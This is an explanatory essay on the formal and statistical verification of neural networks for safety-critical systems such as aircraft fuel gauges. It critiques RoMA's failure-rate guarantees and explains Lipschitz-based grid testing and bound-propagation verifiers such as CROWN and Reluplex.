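The required sample size suggests that gRoMA could not establish a failure limit of 10^-9 in practice. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA uses for its guarantee, lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples this limit requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. It is about 2.3 × 10^18, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Counting failures directly and finding none would require only 4.6 billion samples for the same confidence, because the number grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure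 limit, whereas Hoeffding's inequality makes it grow with 1/p².

The units also differ, since the limit is per hour and gRoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera that supplies ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a failure probability of 10^-9 per image could mean a failure about every 28,000 hours. With the conversion Butler and Finelli use, the allowed failure probability here falls to about 3 × 10^-14 per image.

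A developer who relied on RoMA's bell curve alone, without Hoeffding's inequality, would have to extrapolate well beyond the observed scores. A tail of 10^-9 begins six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually a little over three above it. Even if the scores were perfectly normal, errors in estimating their mean and standard deviation could change the estimated probability by a factor of about five in either direction.

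The assumption of normality is a bigger worry, because no sample of this size can check it so far from the mean. Suppose one disturbance in a million makes the network confidently wrong, and the scores from all the others follow a bell curve. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss the exception and pass the Anderson–Darling test, and RoMA could then report a failure rate of 10^-9 when the true rate is a thousand times higher. Passing the test means only that the sample showed no clear departure from normality, so Levy and Katz go too far in believing that it guarantees the soundness of the scores. Levy and Perl concede that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

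### The comparison with exact counting

Levy and Perl's main evidence for RoMA's accuracy is a comparison with an exact method. They report that RoMA came within 1% of the true failure probabilities in under 16 minutes, and they describe small collision-avoidance networks as the kind for which exact calculation is feasible. Their account differs from the original experiment.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for calculating a network's violation rate, the share of inputs for which it breaks a safety rule. A formal solver checks whether a range of inputs contains any that break the rule and any that obey it. If the range contains both, the method cuts it in half and checks each half the same way. Eventually every part is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and adding up the unsafe parts gives the violation rate. In a small example with two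 inputs, 8,951 of 10,201 input combinations broke the rule, or 87.7%.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) ran both methods on twelve networks in *Towards Robust LLMs*. The exact count finished within 24 hours on six of them, all small artificial networks with two or five inputs, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact figure on each. The exact count was faster than RoMA on two of the six. It didn't finish on any of the five collision-avoidance networks, so there was no exact figure to compare with RoMA's. The 16-minute figure is for these five networks, and the 1% figure is for the six on which the exact count finished.

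RoMA's results on the collision-avoidance networks have some indirect support. Marzari and colleagues had used a randomised version of their method to calculate 99% confidence intervals for the same five networks and rule. RoMA's estimates of the violation rates range from 0.8% to 2.8%, and each falls inside the corresponding interval. But the intervals are between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points wide, so this comparison would not have revealed a moderate error.

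An accuracy of one percentage point is enough to choose between two networks, or to discover that one fails on 3% of disturbances, but it is ten million times too coarse to check a limit of 10^-9. Violations were also common in the six networks with exact answers, affecting between 10% and 95% of inputs, so a sample of ordinary size would contain many of them. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about how well RoMA extrapolates to failures that don't appear in the sample.

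An assessor who has the weights of such small networks doesn't need to extrapolate. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) calculate guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a failure probability for a given distribution of inputs. Their program took 21 seconds on average for a set of robustness questions about collision-avoidance networks. Formal solvers also attempt worst-case questions about these networks, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) allowed them 116 seconds for each. RoMA's advantage is that it can be used on much larger networks and on networks whose suppliers won't disclose the weights, but in those cases nobody has an exact answer to compare its results with.

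### Typing errors

Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, using them to classify sentences as positive or negative. They imitated typing errors by replacing one character at a time. The resulting scores failed the normality test even after the Box–Cox transformation, so RoMA's guarantee did not apply.

The estimates were nevertheless close to the exact figures. From 500 altered versions of each of 500 sentences, Levy and colleagues estimated that the two models gave the right answer 94.44% and 93.94% of the time. Because a sentence has a limited number of possible single-character errors, they could also try every one in all 1,821 test sentences, which gave exact figures of 94.61% and 93.84%.

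The accuracy of this average is only weak evidence that the scores are normal. With a failure rate of about 6%, a quarter of a million samples contain thousands of failures, and an average over that many will usually be accurate even if the scores aren't normal. The exhaustive test is more impressive because it gives a complete answer for those sentences. It can't be extended very far, since the number of combinations grows rapidly once a sentence may contain several errors.

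When the normality test fails, Levy and Perl suggest either testing exhaustively or redefining the disturbances until the scores pass. Their example is replacing words with others of similar meaning, which produced normal scores for 82% of sentences with one version of BERT and 75% with the other. A certificate for changes of wording might be useful, but it would not cover typing errors, which users will still make. Levy and Perl say that the uncertified range should be stated openly. Even so, letting developers redefine the disturbances when the test fails could lead them to certify against the hazards that are easiest to measure.

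### Conformal prediction

Levy and Perl mention conformal prediction, another black-box method, as a possible future alternative. It doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve. To apply it to the fuel gauge, a tester could take 999 flights for which the true mass is known, compute the gauge's error on each and sort the errors by size. If the 950th smallest is 80 kg, the gauge should display its estimate plus or minus 80 kg. The true mass will then lie within the displayed range at least 95% of the time, provided the new flight comes from the same population as the other 999.

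The proof relies on symmetry. If nothing distinguishes the new flight from the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. This argument is stronger than the basis for the error bars that Kurd and Kelly examined, because it holds for any distribution of errors and however badly the network performs, although a poor network gets a wide range.

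The 95% is an average over all flights, though, and the misses need not be spread evenly. If nine flights in ten are gentle and the rest have steep banks, the range could contain the true mass on 97% of the gentle flights and only 77% of the steep ones, and the average would still be 95%. The method also doesn't limit how far outside the range the true mass can lie. An error bound of 80 kg that covered steep banks would rule out any larger error on those flights too. Raising the confidence level in conformal prediction isn't a practical substitute for such a bound, because a miss rate of 10^-9 would require about a billion flights with known masses.

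### Whether an average is enough

Levy and Katz defend averages by arguing that regulators already accept them. Jet engines, for example, sometimes fail, and manufacturers calculate how often and design the aircraft to withstand the failures. Levy and Katz assume that disturbances arise by chance and not from an attacker, so they consider the typical case more realistic than the worst one.

The comparison with engines is only partly apt. A failure rate makes sense for a network because the inputs it receives in service vary at random, even though its response to each one is fixed. But a second engine adds a great deal of protection because two engines usually wear out at different times, whereas two copies of a network make the same mistake on the same input. Aviation also doesn't measure the reliability of its flight software, as AVSI acknowledged. Tests can't demonstrate a failure rate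 of 10^-9 for either neural networks or conventional programs, so it would be unfair to reject networks for that reason. Conventional programs do, however, have other evidence to support them.

Worst-case proofs also have gaps. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, notes that formal verification struggles with large systems and often can't handle properties that have no mathematical formula, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. For a large network that recognises pedestrians, statistical evidence may be the best available, and a measured failure rate is much better than no evidence if its limits are stated honestly.

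Testing can also be enough when the network has only a modest target to meet. If a conventional gauge backs up the neural one, the engineers might accept one bad reading in 10,000, and 30,000 independent tests without a failure would support that figure. The safety case would then depend on the two gauges not failing together. Butler and Finelli's argument applies to that claim too, so the engineers would need evidence for it other than a test record, such as the fact that the second gauge measures the fuel by a different physical principle.

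## How can a grid of tests bound the error between the test points?

A test on one input provides evidence about nearby inputs only if something limits how quickly the error can change. Suppose a network's error is 0.01 at a test point and changes by at most 4 times the distance the input moves. The error is then at most 0.03 anywhere within 0.005 of that point, so no more tests are needed there. Zakrzewski developed this idea into a full verification method for aircraft fuel gauges. The patent application dates from December 1999, according to Global Patent Index's *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), and Zakrzewski (2001) presented the method in the conference paper *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*.

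The number 4 in this example is a Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if, for any two inputs v and z,

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K × (distance between v and z)

The distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For a function of one input, K limits how steep the graph can be. Any larger number also satisfies the definition, so overestimating K loosens the error bound but keeps it valid. Underestimating K can make the bound false.

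### Replacing a look-up table

The simpler of Zakrzewski's two cases is a network that replaces a look-up table. Fuel systems have long used such tables to describe a tank's geometry, for example to convert three numbers that describe the plane of the fuel's surface into a quantity of fuel. The tables grow quickly as inputs are added. A table with five inputs and 20 values of each has 3.2 million entries, while a network with five inputs and a single hidden layer of 30 units has 211 weights and biases. Zakrzewski assumes that the table is already trustworthy, so it can serve as the reference function, which is treated as correct when measuring the network's error.

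The analyst first sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. These limits define a box, and the aircraft's software moves any reading outside the box to a permitted value nearby, as it would for the table. Grid lines divide the box into small cells. The analyst runs the network and the table at every corner of every cell and records the difference between their outputs. A Lipschitz constant for the error then bounds the difference inside each cell, and the largest of these bounds holds for the whole box. If that bound is too loose, the analyst can add grid lines and reuse the earlier results.

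The same procedure bounds the network's output, which designers of other software may need to know, if the analyst records the output instead of the error. The analyst can also get a cruder range from the weights alone when the hidden units use a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which stays between −1 and 1. The output then differs from the output bias by at most the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. Zakrzewski notes that this range holds for every input but may be much wider than the range of outputs the network produces inside the box.

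A sharper version of the method also needs the test grid to include all the table's grid lines, because the table's slope changes abruptly there. The network therefore saves memory on the aircraft, but someone on the ground still has to produce every entry of the table it replaces.

### Calculating K from the weights

For a network with one hidden layer, K follows from the weights in a few steps. Suppose the input moves from z to v. The sum in hidden unit k changes by the unit's weights times the changes in the inputs, and its bias drops out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum changes by at most ‖w_k‖ times the distance moved, where ‖w_k‖ is the square root of the sum of the unit's squared input weights. The activation function multiplies this change by at most its steepest slope s, which is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the logistic function, another S-shaped curve. The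 output layer then multiplies the result by the unit's output weight a_k. Adding the largest possible contribution from every unit gives

K = s × (|a_1| ‖w_1‖ + |a_2| ‖w_2‖ + …)

For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units that use the hyperbolic tangent. The first unit has input weights 3 and 4 and output weight 0.4, and the second has input weights 0.6 and 0.8 and output weight −1. The square roots are 5 and 1, so K is 0.4 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 3. The smallest valid constant is no more than 2, because the two units respond to the same combination of inputs with opposite signs and partly cancel. The formula gives a larger value because it adds their contributions as if they always reinforced each other.

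Zakrzewski also derives a formula that multiplies the norms of the two weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This formula gives 5.5 for the same network. In Zakrzewski's simulations, the unit-by-unit formula usually gave the lower figure. Both formulas give valid upper limits, so the analyst can calculate both and keep the smaller.

K can also be smaller in one cell than over the whole box. The hyperbolic tangent is steepest where a unit's sum is zero, and within a small cell most units' sums stay well away from zero. Zakrzewski therefore suggests replacing s with a separate limit for each unit in each cell. This can only lower K, but the analyst must recalculate K for every cell.

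The table also has a Lipschitz constant, found by dividing the differences between neighbouring entries by their spacing. The error is the network's output minus the table's, so if the table's constant is 1 and the network's is 3, the error's constant is at most 4. This bound is also conservative. A well-trained network rises and falls with the table, so the error should change much more slowly than either.

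### The two cones

The bound is easiest to derive for a single input. Let e1 and e2 be the errors at the left and right ends of a cell of width h, and let K be the constant for the error. At a distance t from the left end, the error is at most e1 + Kt, and it is also at most e2 + K(h − t). On a graph, the possible errors form a cone that opens to the right from the left-hand test point, and another that opens to the left from the right-hand one. The error has to stay where the cones overlap. Since it can't exceed either upper limit, it can't exceed their average:

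error ≤ (e1 + Kt + e2 + K(h − t)) / 2 = (e1 + e2)/2 + Kh/2

The distance t cancels, so a single limit covers the whole cell. The same argument from below gives a lower limit on the error of (e1 + e2)/2 − Kh/2. With one input, averaging does not loosen the upper limit, because the two upper lines cross at exactly the height the formula gives.

With an error of 0.01 at both ends, K = 4 and h = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. If the analyst halves the spacing and finds the same error at the new test points, the bound falls to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Halving the spacing again gives 0.015. The part that comes from K shrinks in proportion to the spacing, so the analyst can make it as small as the time for testing allows, but never zero.

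With n inputs, each cell has 2^n corners. Zakrzewski averages the limits from all of them, which replaces h/2 with the largest average distance that a point in the cell can have from the corners. If the spacing is the same in every direction, this is about 0.85h for two inputs and 1.52h for five. In the example above, five inputs would raise the part of the bound that comes from K from 0.02 to about 0.06.

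This bound is looser than necessary. A point's average distance to the corners is greatest when the point is itself a corner, where the analyst has already measured the error. If the error is the same at every corner, the cones allow the largest error at the centre of the cell, which with five inputs is only 1.12h from each corner. Working out where the cones overlap would give a tighter bound from the same tests.

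### Using slopes as well as values

The cones allow for the error to climb at the maximum rate K as soon as it leaves a test point. The analyst can usually rule this out by also calculating the slope of the error at each corner. If the slope at a corner is 0.1, the error can't immediately start to climb at a rate of 4 unless its slope can jump.

The sharper version therefore uses a second constant, K′, which limits how quickly the slope can change. The weights determine K′ in much the same way as K, except that a hidden unit's input weights count twice, because they affect both the unit's sum and its slope. From the left end of a one-input cell, where the slope is s1, the error at distance t is at most

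e1 + s1t + K′t²/2

The last term is squared because the slope can drift by at most K′t over the distance t, and the effect of this drift accumulates along the way. Averaging with the corresponding limit from the right end gives

error ≤ (e1 + e2)/2 + Gh/2 + K′h²/4

where G is the steeper of the two slopes, each measured from its end of the cell inwards.

Suppose the errors are again 0.01, both inward slopes are 0.1, K′ is 100 and h is 0.01. The bound is 0.01 + 0.0005 + 0.0025 = 0.013, compared with 0.03 from the cones. If the measurements stay the same, halving the spacing cuts the last term to a quarter and lowers the bound to about 0.011.

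The middle term shrinks only in proportion to h, but with one input it doesn't make the bound loose. If the error has an upward slope of G at the start of the cell, it will be about Gh higher at the far end, apart from the effect of the drift. The bound can therefore exceed the largest error in the cell by at most K′h²/2, so the slack shrinks with the square of the spacing.

The improvement is less complete with several inputs. Zakrzewski's formula combines the steepest slope at any corner with the largest average distance, although the two may not occur at the same point. For example, in a square cell where the error rises steadily along one axis, the formula's bound on the rise above the average is 0.85Gh, but the actual rise is 0.5Gh. Part of the slack therefore shrinks only in proportion to the spacing, though this part will be small if the error is nearly flat, as it should be for a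 well-trained network.

The sharper version also requires a smooth activation function. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so no K′ exists for a ReLU network such as Sidrane and colleagues' fuel gauge. The cones still work for that network because a ReLU's slope never exceeds 1.

### Noisy sensors

The second case, a network that estimates the amount of fuel in a tank from sensor readings, raises two further difficulties. Not every combination of readings is possible, because the sensors respond to the same fuel and two neighbouring ones won't give opposite extremes. There is also no table of right answers, since noise can produce identical readings from slightly different amounts of fuel.

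*Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the method to such networks by laying the grid over the physical state of the tank instead of the readings. In the patent's example, the state has five components: two angles for the aircraft's attitude, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel's temperature and the size of the acceleration. These can vary independently, so they do fill a box. For each state x, a simulation supplies the true fuel mass φ(x) and the readings ψ(x) that noiseless sensors would give. The network f receives ψ(x) + ζ, where ζ is the noise.

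The network's error is therefore f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x). Subtracting and then adding f(ψ(x)), its output for noiseless readings, splits the error into two parts:

[f(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(ψ(x))] + [f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)]

The second bracket compares two functions of the state and contains no noise, so the analyst can apply the grid method to it by treating the simulated sensors and the network as one function. The Lipschitz constant of this combined function is at most the product of the sensors' constant and the network's, because a change in the state passes through the sensors and then the network. Zakrzewski also stores the simulation's two functions as look-up tables, so that the earlier formulas for a table's constants apply to them.

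The first bracket is the effect of the noise, which is at most the network's constant times the length of ζ (the square root of the sum of the squared sensor errors). Suppose nine readings can each be wrong by up to 0.01 and the network's constant is 3. The length of ζ is then at most 0.03, so the noise adds at most 0.09 to the bound. This is three times the entire bound from the cones in the earlier example, and a finer grid does not reduce it.

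The noise term covers the worst case, in which every sensor has its largest error at once, in the combination that affects the network most. Zakrzewski deliberately does not analyse how likely that is. The two brackets may also reach their worst cases in different states, so their sum can exceed any error the gauge could make. The result holds only if the noise stays within its assumed limits and the simulation is accurate.

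Sidrane and colleagues describe the tank, the noise and the network in one optimisation problem instead of adding separate worst cases. A solver then searches for the combination that produces the largest error. They found a worst error of about 15%, with error limits between 5% and 10% in most regions. They limit the noise to three standard deviations, which covers 96.81% of the possible combinations.

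They present their method as an advance on Zakrzewski's because it handles several hidden layers, compares the network with the physical equations instead of a table, and does not need a grid. Their tank example still involved a grid, though, because the tank's shape came from a computer-aided design model as look-up tables, which divided the problem into 7,488 cells. They solved a separate optimisation problem in each cell, and the whole calculation took about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores.

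### The number of tests

A grid with m points for each of n inputs needs m^n tests. Five inputs at 100 points each need 10^10 evaluations. At six millionths of a second per evaluation, the speed of Sidrane and colleagues' gauge, one processor would take about 17 hours to evaluate the network alone. A sixth input would increase this to about 70 days.

Laying the grid over the state instead of the readings greatly reduces the number of test points. Sidrane and colleagues' gauge has twelve readings, but its state has only four components: fuel mass, roll, pitch and air pressure. With 100 points per dimension, a grid over the state has 10^8 points, while a grid over the readings has 10^24. This reduction is possible because the noise term covers all twelve dimensions of noise with a single multiplication.

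Zakrzewski (2004) calculated how much testing a coarser grid would need in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, a later patent application. With 20 intervals, or 21 points, per input, five inputs need about 4 million tests. Ten inputs need 1.67 × 10^13, which would take just under ten days at 20 million evaluations a second. Twenty inputs need 2.78 × 10^26, which would take more than 400 billion years. Grids for fuel gauging typically had between one and ten million points, so the method was practical for its intended use. It would have been much less practical for networks that also take earlier readings from each sensor, since every stored reading is another input.

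The sharper bound helps more as the number of inputs grows. Cutting the slack from the cones to a tenth requires ten times as many points along each axis, which with five inputs means 100,000 times as many tests. The sharper bound's slack shrinks with the square of the spacing, so the same reduction requires only about 3.2 times as many points per axis, or about 320 times as many tests.

*Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (Zakrzewski, 2004) uses random sampling for problems with many input variables, because the number of tests needed doesn't depend on the number of variables. About 14 million random tests without a failure would support the claim, with 99.9999% confidence, that fewer than one input point in a million exceeds the error limit. A fuel-gauging grid needed about as many tests and, with a Lipschitz constant, bounded the error at every point in its box.

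### Black-box tests with a white-box constant

The grid is a black-box test, but the error bound between the test points depends on K, which comes from the weights.

Knowing K matters if the network has a narrow spike. A spike 0.5 high and 0.004 wide could fit between two test points 0.01 apart, and every test would pass. But the network would need a slope of at least 250 somewhere to rise and fall that fast, so any valid K is at least 250. With K = 250, the cones give a bound of 0.01 + 250 × 0.005 = 1.26. The analyst would know from this that the grid is too coarse to rule out a spike, but not whether one exists.

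The steepest slope between neighbouring test points gives a tester without the weights only a lower bound on K, because the network may be steeper elsewhere. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes a more refined technique called CLEVER, which samples a network's slopes and uses the statistics of extreme values to predict the steepest. According to the review, this gives tighter figures but no formal certificate. The samples can miss a spike just as the tests can, and the estimate would then not reflect it.

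A supplier who wanted to keep the weights secret could disclose only K, since the assessor needs nothing else from inside the network to apply the cones. The assessor would then have to trust the supplier's value or have someone with access to the weights confirm it.

### Tighter constants

The number of tests the grid needs depends strongly on K. If K is twice as large as necessary, the analyst must halve the spacing to get the same bound, which with five inputs means 32 times as many tests. Better ways of calculating K can therefore save a great deal of computing time.

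Zakrzewski's original formulas cover a single hidden layer. In *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002) applied the approach to networks with several layers of polynomials. Their methods formed the basis of a software tool for checking flight-control networks, and the Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying the tool.

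For an ordinary network with many layers, the simplest method is to multiply the layers' constants. If one layer can magnify a change by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the pair can magnify it by at most 6. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes this product as easy to compute but typically loose. The product is loose because the change that leaves one layer is seldom in the direction that the next layer magnifies most, and the overestimate compounds with every layer.

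Finding the smallest valid constant exactly is much harder. The problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so in the worst case the run time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) nevertheless computes the constant for small networks. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive units, and its constant is the steepness of the steepest piece. The program divides the input space into regions, calculates an upper limit on the steepness in each, and discards any region whose limit is below the greatest steepness found so far. If stopped early, it still returns guaranteed upper and lower limits on the constant.

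One of Splittgerber's networks predicts wine quality from 11 inputs, with two hidden layers of 12 units. Multiplying the layers' constants gave 5.86 for the network's constant, but the exact value, which took 37 seconds to find, was 1.74. A reduction of that size would let an analyst space the tests about 3.4 times more widely if the reference table's own constant is small. A five-input grid would then need about 1/430 as many tests. But exact calculation soon becomes impractical. For a ReLU network with 24 units in each hidden layer instead of 12, the program had not finished after 12 hours.

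Restricting the calculation to a small region makes it faster and gives a tighter bound. Splittgerber shows this on a version of the larger wine network with a different activation function, which sorts pairs of numbers. The constant over the whole input space was 4.23 and took about six minutes to compute. When every input stayed within 0.1 of zero, the constant was 3.32 and took 5 seconds. This is still far too slow for a fine grid, because ten million cells at 5 seconds each would take more than a year and a half. The reduction in the constant is also modest compared with the reduction from replacing the product by the exact value.

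*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) calculates local constants with less computation. It resembles Zakrzewski's suggestion of a separate slope limit for each unit in each cell, but it extends to networks with many layers. It starts with a small ball of inputs and calculates how far each first-layer unit's sum can vary within it. A ReLU unit's slope is exactly 1 if its sum stays positive and exactly 0 if its sum stays negative, so the slope is uncertain only for units whose sums might change sign. The method uses these slopes to calculate a tighter limit on how far the next layer's sums can vary, and continues layer by layer to the output.

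The computing time grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the result is always an upper bound on the true constant, at least in exact arithmetic. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, the bound approached the network's exact slope at the centre of the ball as the ball shrank. A fine grid has small cells, so a grid method would use the bound on regions of this kind.

Some of the tighter methods can underestimate K, a risk that the crude product does not carry. LipSDP, a widely used method on which Xu and Sivaranjani build, calculates K by solving an optimisation problem over matrices with a numerical solver. In theory its answer can never be too low, but on the small wine network Splittgerber got a constant of 1.30 from one variant, when the exact value was 1.74. On another network LipSDP returned 5,895 instead of 10,802. An analyst who used such a figure in the cones could certify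 an error limit that the network exceeds. Xu and Sivaranjani guard against this by checking the solver's answer at each layer and using an explicit formula if the check fails. A safety case that relied on any of these methods would need a similar check.

Developers can also design a network to have a small constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, reports that the most common choice by far is to build every layer with a constant of at most 1. The product of the layers' constants is then also at most 1, however many layers there are. This removes most of the work of calculating K, but it restricts what the network can learn. For example, a ReLU network can't learn the absolute value function if that product has to stay below 2, even though the function's constant is 1. Activation functions that sort their inputs avoid this particular problem.

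An accurate gauge cannot have a smaller K than the task requires. If the true fuel mass changes by 5 units when the readings change by 1, the gauge's estimate must also change by about 5, so the gauge will magnify sensor noise by about the same factor. A smaller K would reduce the noise term, but the gauge would then respond too weakly to real changes in the fuel.

Even with the best possible constant, a grid takes too many tests when the network has very many inputs. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and testing every combination of just the darkest and brightest pixel values would take about 10^236 tests. To prove anything about a network that takes images as input, the analyst has to calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once instead of testing a grid of points.

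## How are limits on the output computed from the network's weights?

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how such a calculation works. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1. The first unit passes x on unchanged because x is never negative. The second stays at zero until x reaches 0.5 and then rises as fast as the first, so f climbs from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. Its true range is [0, 0.5]. A graph makes this obvious, but nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs. A program that verifies networks, or verifier, has to derive the range from the weights, and the main methods differ in how close they come to the true range and how long they take.

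### Interval propagation

The simplest method records a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper limit and each negative weight by its input's lower limit, then adds the results. To find the lower limit, it swaps the two input limits. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives limits on the output and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

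In the example, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1. Interval propagation therefore gives [−0.5, 1], which contains the true range but is three times as wide.

The extra width comes from combinations that cannot occur. For f to equal −0.5, x would have to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. The interval calculation allows this because it ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. In a deep network, this extra width accumulates with every layer, and the final limits are often too wide to prove anything useful.

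### Straight lines

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the shared input by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat it as equivalent to another well-known method, DeepPoly. Let z be the sum that enters a ReLU, and let l and u be its lower and upper limits. Only an unstable unit, whose sum can have either sign, needs an approximation, because a ReLU is exactly linear on either side of zero:

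αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be anything from 0 to 1.

The example has one unstable unit, with z = x − 0.5, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. Its upper line works out as x/2. Since f subtracts this unit's output, the upper line gives the lower limit on f:

f ≥ x − x/2 = x/2

which is never below 0. The lower line gives the upper limit:

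f ≤ x − α(x − 0.5) = (1 − α)x + α/2

With α = 0 this is x, which can reach 1, so CROWN gives [0, 1]. With α = 1 it is 0.5 for every x, so CROWN gives the exact range, [0, 0.5]. Both ranges are tighter than the interval result because x now appears in both terms and at least partly cancels.

For a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's units and replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient. It then uses the weights to rewrite the result in terms of the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. This gives one straight-line formula above the output and another below it. The extremes of each formula are easy to find because they occur with each input at its upper or lower limit. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

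The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must find limits for every hidden unit before it can bound the output. LeCates and Wu's program Luna gets rough limits from interval propagation, then tightens them with extra backward passes that start from the hidden layers. Tighter limits reduce the number of unstable units and bring the lines around the remaining unstable units closer together.

### Choosing the slopes

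CROWN sets α by a rule of thumb, commonly by picking 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. In the example the areas are equal, so the rule could pick a slope that gives an upper limit of 1 instead of one that gives 0.5.

A successor, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes. In the example, the upper limit is 1 − α/2, which falls as α rises, so the search moves towards α = 1. In a real network, the verifier adjusts the slopes of all the unstable units together by gradient descent, the technique developers use to train networks, but keeps the weights fixed. It uses separate slopes for the upper and lower limits on the output, since the best slopes for one may be poor for the other.

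The search may miss the best slopes, but its limits are still valid because every α from 0 to 1 gives a true lower line. Stopping early only makes the limits looser. Two correct programs can therefore give different limits for the same network. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN, and found that Luna's limits were similar or tighter, partly because the algorithm leaves several choices to the programmer.

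### Splitting the problem

With many unstable units, even the best lines usually leave a gap between the computed range and the true one. The verifier can then split the input range and bound each part separately. If it splits the example at x = 0.5, the second unit is always off in the left half, so f = x there. In the right half the unit is always on, so f = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Together, the two halves give the exact range, [0, 0.5].

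Splitting helps interval propagation much less. On a piece of width w to the right of 0.5, both units' outputs vary by w. These variations cancel, but interval propagation treats them as independent, so its upper limit is 0.5 + w. Proving that f never exceeds 0.51 would require pieces no wider than 0.01, and no finite number of pieces would be enough to prove that f never exceeds 0.5.

Branch and bound is a procedure for deciding when to split the inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that f ≤ 0.6 and the verifier uses lines with α = 0. The upper limit is 1, at x = 1, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier runs the network at x = 1 and gets 0.5, so that input does not violate the claim. It then splits the inputs at 0.5 and finds an upper limit of 0.5 in each half, which proves the claim because the halves cover every input. If the claim had been f ≤ 0.4, the run at x = 1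 would have disproved it without any splitting.

A verifier can also split on a ReLU by assuming that the unit's sum is positive in one subproblem and negative in the other. In the example, this is the same as cutting at x = 0.5. For a network that takes images, halving the range of one pixel does little to tighten the limits on the output, whereas fixing the sign of a unit's sum removes the approximation for that unit. β-CROWN uses these assumptions in the backward pass when it computes the limits for each subproblem.

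The number of subproblems can double with each round of splitting, so the order in which they are checked matters. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, give the example of a network with two inputs. Two rounds of splitting produced four subproblems, of which two were proved, one was still a false alarm and one contained a real counterexample. Their method, Oliva, favours the subproblems with the worst bounds, and it reached a counterexample with two fewer bounding calculations. On image classifiers it was up to 80 times faster than existing methods. It helps most when a counterexample exists, because a proof has to cover every subproblem whatever the order.

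*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the time proofs take. The usual procedure fixes one ReLU at a time and recalculates the bounds after each step, but most of these intermediate calculations fail. The new method fixes several ReLUs at once and searches for the point at which the bounds become good enough, which reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

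### Exact methods

Other verifiers start from an exact description of the network and use it to search for a counterexample. The best-known early example is Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It is a form of satisfiability solving, in which a program either finds values that meet a list of constraints or shows that none exist.

To prove that f stays below 0.6, Reluplex would search for an x with f ≥ 0.6. It treats the second unit's sum z and output y as separate variables and at first ignores the rule that y = ReLU(z). The remaining constraints are linear, and the simplex method, a standard technique for such problems, might return x = 0.8 and y = 0. But z is then 0.3, so y should also be 0.3. Correcting y lowers f to 0.5, below the required 0.6, so the program has to adjust x again. If the same unit repeatedly needs correcting, Reluplex splits it into two cases. When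 z is positive, f = 0.5, and when z is negative, f = x, which is below 0.5. Neither case allows f to reach 0.6, so there is no counterexample.

Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable unit a switch d, which is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ud, y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. If d is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. A general-purpose solver can then find the largest output that satisfies all the conditions.

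Such solvers usually begin by letting d take fractional values. The conditions on y then reduce to y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line. The solver can also use both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, whereas CROWN uses only one. In the example, this is already enough to give the exact range. But the solver must solve a linear optimisation problem at every step, which takes much longer than a backward pass. Zhang and colleagues report that exact encodings can be very slow and don't scale to large networks.

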